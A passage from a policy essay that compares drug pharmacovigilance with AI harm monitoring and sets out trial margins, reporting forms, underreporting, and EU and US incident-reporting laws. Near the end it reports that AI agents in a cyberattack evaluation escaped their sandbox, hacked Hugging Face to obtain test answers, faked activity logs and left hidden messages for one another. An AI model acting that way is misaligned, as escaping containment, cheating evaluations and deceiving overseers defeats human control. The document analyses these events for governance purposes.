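| 1.8 or higher | The company needs more data before it applies for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug, but the company generally has to show afterwards that the figure is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial |

The FDA added that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8. It also wanted companies to enrol older and sicker patients, and to appoint an independent committee to decide whether each suspected heart attack or stroke was real. Members of this committee, unlike those of a data monitoring committee, must not know which treatment the patient received.

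The guidance was only a recommendation, but according to Regier and colleagues, every new kind of diabetes drug approved after 2008 went through a dedicated trial, typically with 5,000 to 15,000 people.

### Why the margins need 122 and 611 events

The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of patients. If d events are split about evenly between two groups of equal size, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about 2/√d. Passing requires the logarithm of the estimated ratio plus 1.96 standard errors to be below the logarithm of the margin, M.

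Chance alone will sometimes make a harmless drug look bad. To give such a drug a 90% chance of passing, the company has to leave room for another 1.28 standard errors. This gives ln M = (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√d, and therefore:

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln M)² ≈ 42 ÷ (ln M)²

The natural logarithm of 1.8 is 0.588, so ruling out that margin takes about 122 events. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.262, so ruling out 1.3 takes about 611 events. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide that aimed to rule out 1.8 before approval, was set to run until at least 122 events had occurred.

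Earlier applications had far fewer events. The FDA counted 40 cardiovascular events in the original trials of saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. By the same formula, 40 events are enough to reliably rule out only roughly a tripling of risk. The dedicated trials of the same three drugs recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 events, respectively.

Showing a benefit takes far fewer patients than ruling out a harm. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial to assess safety and tolerability during treatment* tested the diabetes drug Cycloset. In its planning calculations, 160 patients would give a 90% chance of detecting a useful drop in HbA1c in one of the comparisons, but 3,000 patients would give only a 62% chance of ruling out a 50% rise in serious cardiovascular events.

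### What the diabetes trials found, and what they cost

By 2018 companies had completed eight trials under the guidance, and none found an increased risk on the main endpoint, which usually combined cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. Some found a benefit. Empagliflozin reduced the risk of cardiovascular death by 38%, and liraglutide reduced the risk of the combined endpoint by 13%. Companies have kept running such trials, and *Incretin analogues as cardiovascular agents* counts eleven for semaglutide and related drugs, with more than 95,000 patients.

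The trials also revealed harms outside the main endpoint. More patients on saxagliptin than on placebo were hospitalized for heart failure, and patients on canagliflozin had more amputations. In SUSTAIN-6, semaglutide reduced the combined endpoint, but complications of diabetic eye disease were 76% more frequent than on placebo. Investigators found these harms because they had also recorded other outcomes.

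A combined endpoint can also hide differences among its parts. In the empagliflozin trial, cardiovascular deaths fell while non-fatal strokes may have risen. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials* found that such trials were large enough to judge the combined endpoint but not always to judge each part.

Regier and colleagues interviewed ten experts about whether the trials were worth their cost. The first six trials had enrolled almost 50,000 patients. Robert Ratner of the American Diabetes Association thought they had taught doctors very little about heart disease and had used up money and people that other research needed. Robert Eckel of the University of Colorado believed that ordinary trials would probably have revealed any serious problem. Nissen strongly defended the rule, arguing that a common and deadly disease had lacked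 good trials of its drugs. Even supporters had complaints, including that the trials were too short and compared drugs with placebo instead of with one another. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* raises the concern that only drug companies can afford such trials, which makes independent checks difficult.

Not all reformers wanted weaker rules. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* summarizes a 2018 expert group's proposals, which included making 1.3 the only margin for approval and considering heart failure or kidney damage as part of the main endpoint.

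In March 2020 the FDA withdrew its 2008 guidance and replaced it with a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), that recommends a minimum amount of exposure to the drug instead of a maximum risk ratio. Companies should have at least 4,000 patient-years of data on the new drug from their main trials, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two. The trials should include at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with chronic kidney disease. The FDA still wants experts to check cardiovascular events, but its advisers thought further trials after approval should depend on warning signs in the earlier data.

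This approach is much cheaper but much less sensitive. If 1% of patients a year had a cardiovascular event, and the comparison group was as large as the treated group, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would yield about 80 events across both groups. That is enough to rule out roughly a doubling of risk, but not a 30% increase. The FDA could accept the lower sensitivity because a decade of large trials had not found the harm it feared. AI developers don't have a comparable record.

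### An AI trial with a harm endpoint

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a system in which AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this system or to standard reading.

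The investigators chose interval cancers as their primary endpoint. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. An interval cancer can be a harm by omission, which a count of false alarms would not include. The investigators did not use sensitivity, the obvious measure of benefit, because radiologists can raise it by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have hurt anyone. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

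The investigators set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI system narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. False alarms were no more common with AI.

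Given the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, these rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, or 175 in total. The result is reassuring, but the trial was small for this kind of test. By the formula used for the diabetes trials, a trial would need about 1,260 interval cancers to give an AI system exactly as good as standard reading a 90% chance of passing a 1.20 margin. With 175, such a system would pass less than a quarter of the time. The system in this trial passed because the women in its group had fewer interval cancers, through better reading or luck.

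The results also appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled. Few chatbot versions stay in use for nearly that long, so a chatbot trial needs to be much faster.

### A harm protocol for a chatbot release

Suppose a company whose chatbot has 100 million conversations a day wants to replace its model. It worries about replies that confirm users' delusions, and it assumes that 1 in 1,300 conversations with the current model contains such a reply, which is the rate of severe potential for reality distortion in the Claude study. It could commit to the following plan before testing.

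| | Test before release | Limited release |
|---|---|---|
| Harm endpoint | A reply that confirms a delusion | The same |
| Comparison | Both versions answer the same risky prompts | Equal numbers of users, randomly assigned to each version for four weeks |
| Margin | Upper end of the interval below 1.8 | Below 1.1 |
| Sample | 122 confirmed failures, or about 12,200 answers if 1% fail | About 4,630 confirmed failures, or 6 million conversations |
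| Reviewers | Clinicians who don't know which version wrote the reply | The same clinicians, plus an independent committee that sees results by version |
| Stopping rule | No release if the new version misses the margin | At 200 failures, stop if the new version produced 119 or more |

The second margin is stricter than the FDA's because the company has enough traffic to test for it. Six million conversations are only 6% of a day's traffic, and spreading them over four weeks gives slower harms some time to appear. A margin of 1.3 would also allow too much harm at this scale, since it could permit about 23,000 additional failures a day, compared with about 7,700 for a margin of 1.1.

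Most of the expense would come from confirming the failures. Software can flag suspicious conversations, but people need to check them. If half of the flags are wrong and the company counts them all, a version that is really 30% worse will look only 15% worse. With that error rate, people would have to read about 9,300 conversations, which would take about 770 hours at five minutes each. Users would have to agree to have their conversations read, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

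Some users talk to a chatbot dozens of times a day, so the company should count at most one failure per person. The equivalent of the safety population would be everyone who received at least one reply from the version being tested.

If the two versions were equally good, the chance of the new one producing 119 or more of the first 200 failures would be less than 0.5%. The committee could look at the results more often, but every look adds a chance of a false alarm, so the company has to set a threshold for each look in advance. The company should also report any death or hospital admission to the committee immediately. The committee should read that user's conversations, but one death doesn't have to end the trial, since some users will die during any four weeks.

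The company needs a second endpoint, with its own count and margin, for omissions such as failing to direct a suicidal user to help. To catch harms that neither endpoint covers, the clinicians should read a random sample of ordinary conversations without a checklist and write down whatever worries them.

Comparing each release only with the previous one can let harm build up. If each of ten successive releases causes 5% more harm than the one before, all ten may pass, but the last will cause about 63% more harm than the original. The company should therefore compare every new version with the same older version, or also set an absolute limit on the failure rate.

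## Designing the report form and getting people to use it

Once a product is on general release, its maker depends largely on people to report harms. AI companies could copy much of how drug safety offices handle these reports. But the drug record also shows that a mild label can hide a serious harm and that few people report at all.

### From a phone call to a database entry

Suppose a pharmacist phones a drug company about a woman in her sixties who fainted two days after starting a new blood pressure pill. The company checks for four elements: a patient, a reporter, a suspected product and an event. It doesn't need the patient's name, because an age, a sex or initials are enough to suggest a real person. It needs a reporter so that someone can answer questions later. A report with all four elements is a valid case, even if the company knows nothing about the dose or the woman's other medicines.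 A longer list of compulsory fields would stop people who don't have the answers from reporting.

The woman's daughter may have reported the same faint on a website, and the hospital may have reported it to the regulator. Staff and software compare ages, dates, products and reactions to find such duplicates, and link them into one case. If they miss a duplicate, the same faint is counted twice, but wrongly merging reports from two patients loses a case, which is serious when a rare harm has only a handful of reports.

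A coder then picks the MedDRA dictionary entry closest to what the reporter said. Each entry belongs to a "preferred term" and several broader headings. "Fainting" falls under the preferred term "syncope", but "loss of consciousness" is a separate preferred term, so a reviewer who searched only for "syncope" would miss faints coded as "loss of consciousness".

Finally, the company asks the pharmacist for any missing information. Balendran and colleagues list what a full drug report contains, including the batch number, the reason for the prescription, other medicines the patient was taking and what happened to the patient.

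### How coding hid suicidal behaviour in Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with major depression. The trial, Study 329, randomly assigned 275 of them to take paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 article on the results presented paroxetine as safe and effective.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from GSK's own documents. After negotiation, GSK gave the researchers remote access to about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which investigators had recorded what happened to each patient. Neither of the drugs tested did better than placebo on any outcome planned in the protocol. Scores on a depression scale from 0 to 52 fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a gap that chance could explain. Suicidal thoughts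 and behaviour were more common on paroxetine.

The protocol did not name a coding dictionary, so the company could decide later what to call each event. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, the new analysis moved some events from "mood lability" to the more serious category of suicidality. A doctor who saw "mood lability" in a table of side effects would probably think of tearfulness. The corrections relied on original forms for only 34% of participants, so other events may also be miscoded.

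*Duty to Warn* recounts that researchers who read the full study reports for four antidepressants found the same practice. The written narratives clearly described suicide attempts, but these were labelled "emotional lability" or "worsening depression". *Why are there deadly drugs?* adds that some companies have disguised the nature of reactions in their reports to regulators.

GSK maintained that the 2001 article on Study 329 "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". Two of the people who later reanalysed the study with Le Noury had worked against GSK in lawsuits over its drugs, one as an expert witness and one as a paid analyst. But the team published its data and code, so a sceptical reader can check how it classified each event.

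An AI company could make the same mistake by filing a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm under "tone". To guard against this, it should finalize its list of codes before the reports arrive and have two people code every serious case. It should also keep the reporter's original words, since nobody can recode a case from the code alone.

### How many harms go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers had searched intensively for adverse reactions and worked out how many had reached a reporting scheme. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Doctors were not much better at reporting more serious reactions, for which the median under-reporting rate was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

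Reviewers usually can't correct for underreporting reliably by multiplying the number of reports, because they seldom know the underreporting rate for the drug in question. Ten reports would represent about 167 real cases at the median rate, but about 56 at a rate of 82% and 500 at 98%.

Reporting rates vary widely even for dramatic reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin comes away. Over six years, the national scheme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. At one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of cases in a group of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

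*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why professionals don't report. The table shows how many studies found each reason and, on average, how many of the people surveyed gave it.

| Reason | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
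| Lack of time or interest, or forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on sale are safe, with their serious harms already known | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Belief that nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
| No form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |

Surveys like these probably miss the people who never noticed a reaction. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 55 of 132 respondents had never sent a report. Of those, 78% said they would have reported any reaction they knew about. Presumably some of them had seen reactions and mistaken them for something else.

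Lectures and workshops raise reporting, but García-Abeijon and colleagues found that the effect fades, so they need repeating. Attitudes had changed little since the group's 2009 review. Another approach is to let more people report. Britain opened its Yellow Card scheme to patients in 2005, and European law extended direct patient reporting across the EU from 2012. Patients can describe things a doctor may never hear about, such as how a reaction affected their work or sleep.

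There is usually no doctor or pharmacist between a consumer chatbot and its users, so users will have to be the main reporters. The reasons in the table suggest putting the form inside the product, keeping it short and telling people that a suspicion is enough to make a report. Relatives also need a way to report because users who have adopted a false belief are unlikely to complain, as the study of Claude conversations suggested.

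### What the existing AI records contain

The two best-known public records of AI harm depend mainly on journalists. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers headlines from around the world. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the entries in such collections are typically news events. One example is New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. That is worth recording, but it concerns a police department's decision rather than how a particular product failed.

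News coverage favours dramatic cases. If a chatbot slightly overstated the safe dose of a common medicine to thousands of people, no single conversation would make a good story. Reporters also rarely specify which version of a model was involved, so an engineer can't tell whether the fault is still there. These databases are useful for finding kinds of misuse nobody had considered, but much less useful for deciding whether one product is getting worse.

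American law requires manufacturers to file reports on medical devices, so these reports don't depend on news coverage. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. Basic information was missing from these reports more often than from reports on devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
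|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts printed beside it (610 of 943 reports) give 65%, but 65% is still well above 43%.

The reports were also concentrated in a few products. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. Their table by product type doesn't support a figure that high, because the four largest types account for 776 reports, or 82%. Two types, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor sold to consumers, account for 63%. Those two products aren't necessarily the most dangerous, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

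The labels were also unreliable. Only two reports had the code for death, and in both cases the family had not blamed the device. Many "malfunctions" of the glucose monitor were user errors, such as using an expired test strip. A system for monitoring heart rhythms had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the staff. Follow-up often failed too, and manufacturers noted that users had stopped replying.

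Some faults would not show up even in perfect reports. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This isn't evidence of a fault, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, but no individual doctor has seen anything worth reporting.

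### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied one in a large American hospital system, where doctors could comment on each note inside the app. The app is close to the ideal place for a report form, because the doctor has just heard the conversation and can see the error.

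Even so, doctors commented on only 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never left a comment, and one left 151, almost a third of the total. The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to sort the remaining 390 by topic. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Others were about conditions that the patient didn't have, or missing discussions of the risks of surgery.

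The 0.93% is a reporting rate, and the error rate could be far higher, because a doctor can correct a note without telling anyone. The mix of topics is also misleading. Sleep medicine made up 17% of the safety comments, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. The comments did give the hospital a list of specific faults, which it could look for by checking a random sample of notes against recordings.

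### A form for AI, with an example

For a chatbot, the four minimum elements could be an affected person, a reporter, a system and an event. "My brother", "the pharmacy's chatbot" and a sentence about what happened should be enough to open a case. Engineers need much more than that to find the cause, but users can't supply most of it. The product should attach the following automatically, with the reporter's consent:

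- the exact model version that answered, since companies change models without telling users
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or another business gives the model
- the tools it could use and what it had permission to do, such as sending email or spending money
- the transcript, and for an agent, a log of its actions

The person then describes the outcome and who suffered it. The form should also accept several conversations at once. Dai, Raji and colleagues give the example of someone whose partner has heard from a chatbot for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". No single message would show that pattern.

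Here is an invented report on a wrong dose of ibuprofen.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Pharmacy chain's chat assistant, model release of 18 November 2026 | Product |
| System prompt | Copy attached, including a rule to keep answers under 60 words | Product |
| Tools and permissions | Could search the shop's catalogue but did not; no access to purchases | Product |
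| Transcript | Six messages from 24 November; mother removed the child's name | Product |
| Event | Mother asked how much ibuprofen to give. Assistant answered 5 ml without asking which product she had | Mother |
| Affected person | Boy, 14 months, 10 kg; not the user | Mother |
| Outcome | Eight doses in two days, then vomiting and kidney injury; two nights in hospital; recovered | Mother and hospital |
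| Other possible causes | Stomach infection with dehydration | Hospital |
| Reporter | Mother, who agrees to follow-up | Mother |
| Codes | Serious; accidental overdose; acute kidney injury; failure to ask about strength | Reviewer |
| Linked reports | One from the hospital pharmacist about the same child | Reviewer |

Five millilitres of a common children's liquid contains 100 mg of ibuprofen, a normal dose for a child of this weight. The mother had infant drops, which are twice as strong, so each 5 ml dose gave the boy 200 mg. Someone who read only the transcript might conclude that the answer was correct. With the other fields, an engineer can repeat the question without the 60-word rule, or with the catalogue search turned on, and see whether the assistant then asks about the product.

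MedDRA has terms for the overdose and the kidney injury, but "failure to ask about strength" describes the assistant's behaviour, and there is no agreed dictionary for AI behaviour. Two companies could therefore record the same fault under different names.

### Who reports, who receives and who acts

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, identify six choices that the designers of any such system have to make. For a widely used chatbot, reasonable answers might be:

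- **Events:** companies must report a short list of grave harms, and anyone may report anything else, including near misses.
- **Information and process:** the form above, as a button in the product and as a web page for people who don't use it.
- **Reporters:** the developer and any business that builds on the model have a duty to report; users, relatives and professionals have the option.
- **Timeline:** the law sets deadlines for companies, and the public can report at any time.
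- **Sharing:** one office receives the reports and passes each to the agency that deals with that kind of harm. The public sees a version without transcripts.
- **Penalties and protections:** people who report honestly get legal protection, and companies that conceal harms pay for it.

Gailmard and colleagues want the list of incidents that must be reported to start narrow, because broad criteria bring an agency too many trivial reports. As an example of how to protect people who report, they point to American aviation, where pilots voluntarily report safety problems to NASA. NASA has no power to punish them, and reporting can protect a pilot from having their flying certificate suspended.

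In their proposal for "aggregated individual reporting", Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that collecting reports is not enough. People would report their experiences with one particular system, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. They contrast two American schemes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation resulting from the complaints as a whole. The staff of VAERS, the vaccine database, look for patterns across reports and have found real side effects that way.

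The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the reporting system. A developer knows when it changed the model and can restore the old version, but it can ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside body can publish what it finds, but it can't fix the problems, and many such projects close when their grants run out. I think a large chatbot's report button should send every report to the developer and a copy to a publicly funded office, so that neither can discard a report unnoticed.

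### Privacy, false reports and the reading load

A chat transcript may include a medical history, an employer's documents or private information about someone who never agreed to share it. Reporters should be able to remove passages, though the form should warn them that removing an earlier message may make a later one harder to understand. Balendran and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive reports in private databases with restricted access. Filing a report should also stop the company from automatically deleting the conversation, or the evidence may be lost before anyone reads it.

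Some reports will be false. Dai, Raji and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings, and users who coax a chatbot into saying something outrageous. AI companies have an advantage over drug companies because they can check their own logs to see whether a reported conversation took place, but they can't tell from the logs whether anyone went to hospital. Reviewers should also be careful about dismissing a sudden burst of similar complaints as a coordinated campaign, since a faulty update, like GPT-4o's in April 2025, would also produce one.

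Reviewing the reports could be the largest cost. If users of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day reported as often as the doctors with the scribe, the company would receive 930,000 reports a day, more in a week than the FDA receives in a year for all products. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce a more manageable 1,000 reports a day. At ten minutes each, that would be work for about 21 full-time reviewers every day of the week.

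Language models can do some of the sorting. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had GPT-4.1 recode 1,841 reports on AI medical devices without seeing the manufacturers' codes. In 119 reports, the model and the manufacturer gave different codes for whether the event was a death, an injury or a malfunction. Human judges reviewed a sample of the reports in which at least one code of any kind differed. Leaving out ties, they preferred the model's code 88% of the time for the type of event and 74% for the device problem. In one case the manufacturer had recorded an injury, but the text described a stroke patient who vomited and died in a scanner while the camera was badly placed to show her distress. The model coded the event as a death, and all four judges preferred that code.

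For event type, though, about half of the judgments were ties, and the sample gives no information about reports where the model and the manufacturer made the same mistake. A company that used its own model to sort complaints about that model might also repeat the model's blind spots. It would be safer to use a different developer's model and have people read every report that mentions a serious outcome, plus a random sample of the reports the software marks as trivial.

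## Setting the legal threshold for mandatory reports

Drug companies must report the worst harms by a legal deadline, although patients and doctors can choose whether to report. The European Union and three American states have written similar duties for AI developers. Their reporting thresholds differ greatly from the one for drugs, and an incident tested them in the summer of 2026.

### What drug companies must report, and how fast

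In the United States, a company has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA about a suspected reaction to one of its drugs that is both serious and unexpected. "Unexpected" means that the drug's official label doesn't mention the reaction, or mentions only a milder form. In a clinical trial, the limit is 7 days if the reaction killed the patient or threatened their life. Companies report other cases in periodic summaries, every three months for the first three years after approval and then once a year. For drugs on sale, Europe gives companies 15 days to report every serious suspected reaction, expected or not, and 90 days to report the rest.

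Suppose a woman taking a new blood pressure pill is hospitalized with liver failure, and the pill's label lists no liver problems. She also drinks heavily, so nobody can tell whether the pill caused it. The company must still report the case within 15 days. If she had only had a headache, the company could wait and include the case in its next summary.

Suspicion that a drug caused harm is enough for a mandatory report, as it is for a voluntary one. Doctors at three companies might each see a liver failure with another plausible cause, such as alcohol, and dismiss it, while an office that received all three reports could notice the pattern. A company also has a financial reason to blame the alcohol rather than its drug. Under American rules, a report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm, which makes reporting easier.

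In trials, a suspicion that the drug caused an event needs some evidence. A single liver failure can be enough, because the condition is rare and drugs are a well-known cause. A single heart attack among elderly patients usually isn't enough, so the company first compares the number of heart attacks in each trial group.

To apply the rule to a drug already on the market, the company mainly needs to know what happened to the patient, whether that outcome is listed as serious and whether it appears on the label. A trained employee can usually check this in an afternoon.

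### The AI rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, both based on the term "serious incident". This means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
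- serious harm to property or the environment

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition depends mainly on actual harm and leaves out near misses.

Article 73 applies to companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. As with drugs, they must report an incident if there is a reasonable likelihood that the system caused it, even without proof. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance counts breaches of rights only when the interference is significant and large-scale, such as when a recruitment system discriminates. Article 73 has little practical effect so far, because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and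 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 55, which the EU has not postponed, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The office has had the power to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is also true under the drug rule.

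In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier" developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or injury results.
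2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California.

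In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. The task force then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting to federal officials (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an AI system breaks out of its test environment, so for now the task force relies on companies to cooperate.

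| Rule | Who reports | What | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American drug rule | Drug companies | Serious, unexpected suspected reactions | 15 days; 7 for deaths and threats to life in trials | Case data for drugs on sale, without patients' names |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (largely postponed) | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for deaths, 15 for most others | No routine publication |
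| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | No routine publication |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly anonymous summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | In New York, a yearly report from a new state office |
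| White House demand (October 2026) | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Undecided |

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Apparently without being told to, the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

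About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test, KQED reported.

Under California's law, the first three categories of critical safety incident didn't apply because the attack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena checked each condition of the fourth, deception. The agents had cheated, but the public reports available in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so the exception for evaluations probably didn't apply. A materially higher catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, since the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

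On 10 August a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold". About two weeks later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks much like deception, although the question of catastrophic risk remains open.

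The order of events illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law. A developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or what that implies about catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated. If the law requires a report only after the developer has those answers, the state may never receive the report that would prompt an investigation. The drug rule avoids this problem by relying on facts a company can establish quickly.

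California lawmakers amended SB 53 to limit some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. After the breach, the state's emergency office defended this narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

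### OpenAI's notice to the EU

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the information insufficient and sent formal requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations in a similar incident. This account, given in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), comes from Euronews. The European Commission has confirmed that it sent requests to developers of the most advanced models but did not name them.

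Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) found it unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* disagrees because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already on sale in Europe. That argument would not apply if a future escape involved only unreleased models.

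The harm may also have been too small for the breach to count as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta observe that the breach arguably led to none of the four outcomes in the Act's definition. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

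OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly in at least one other case. In September, independent researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) quotes the Commission confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

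Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this to the EU, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed a report without giving its date. The EU doesn't routinely publish these reports, so outsiders can't easily resolve the conflict.

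### Twenty visa applications

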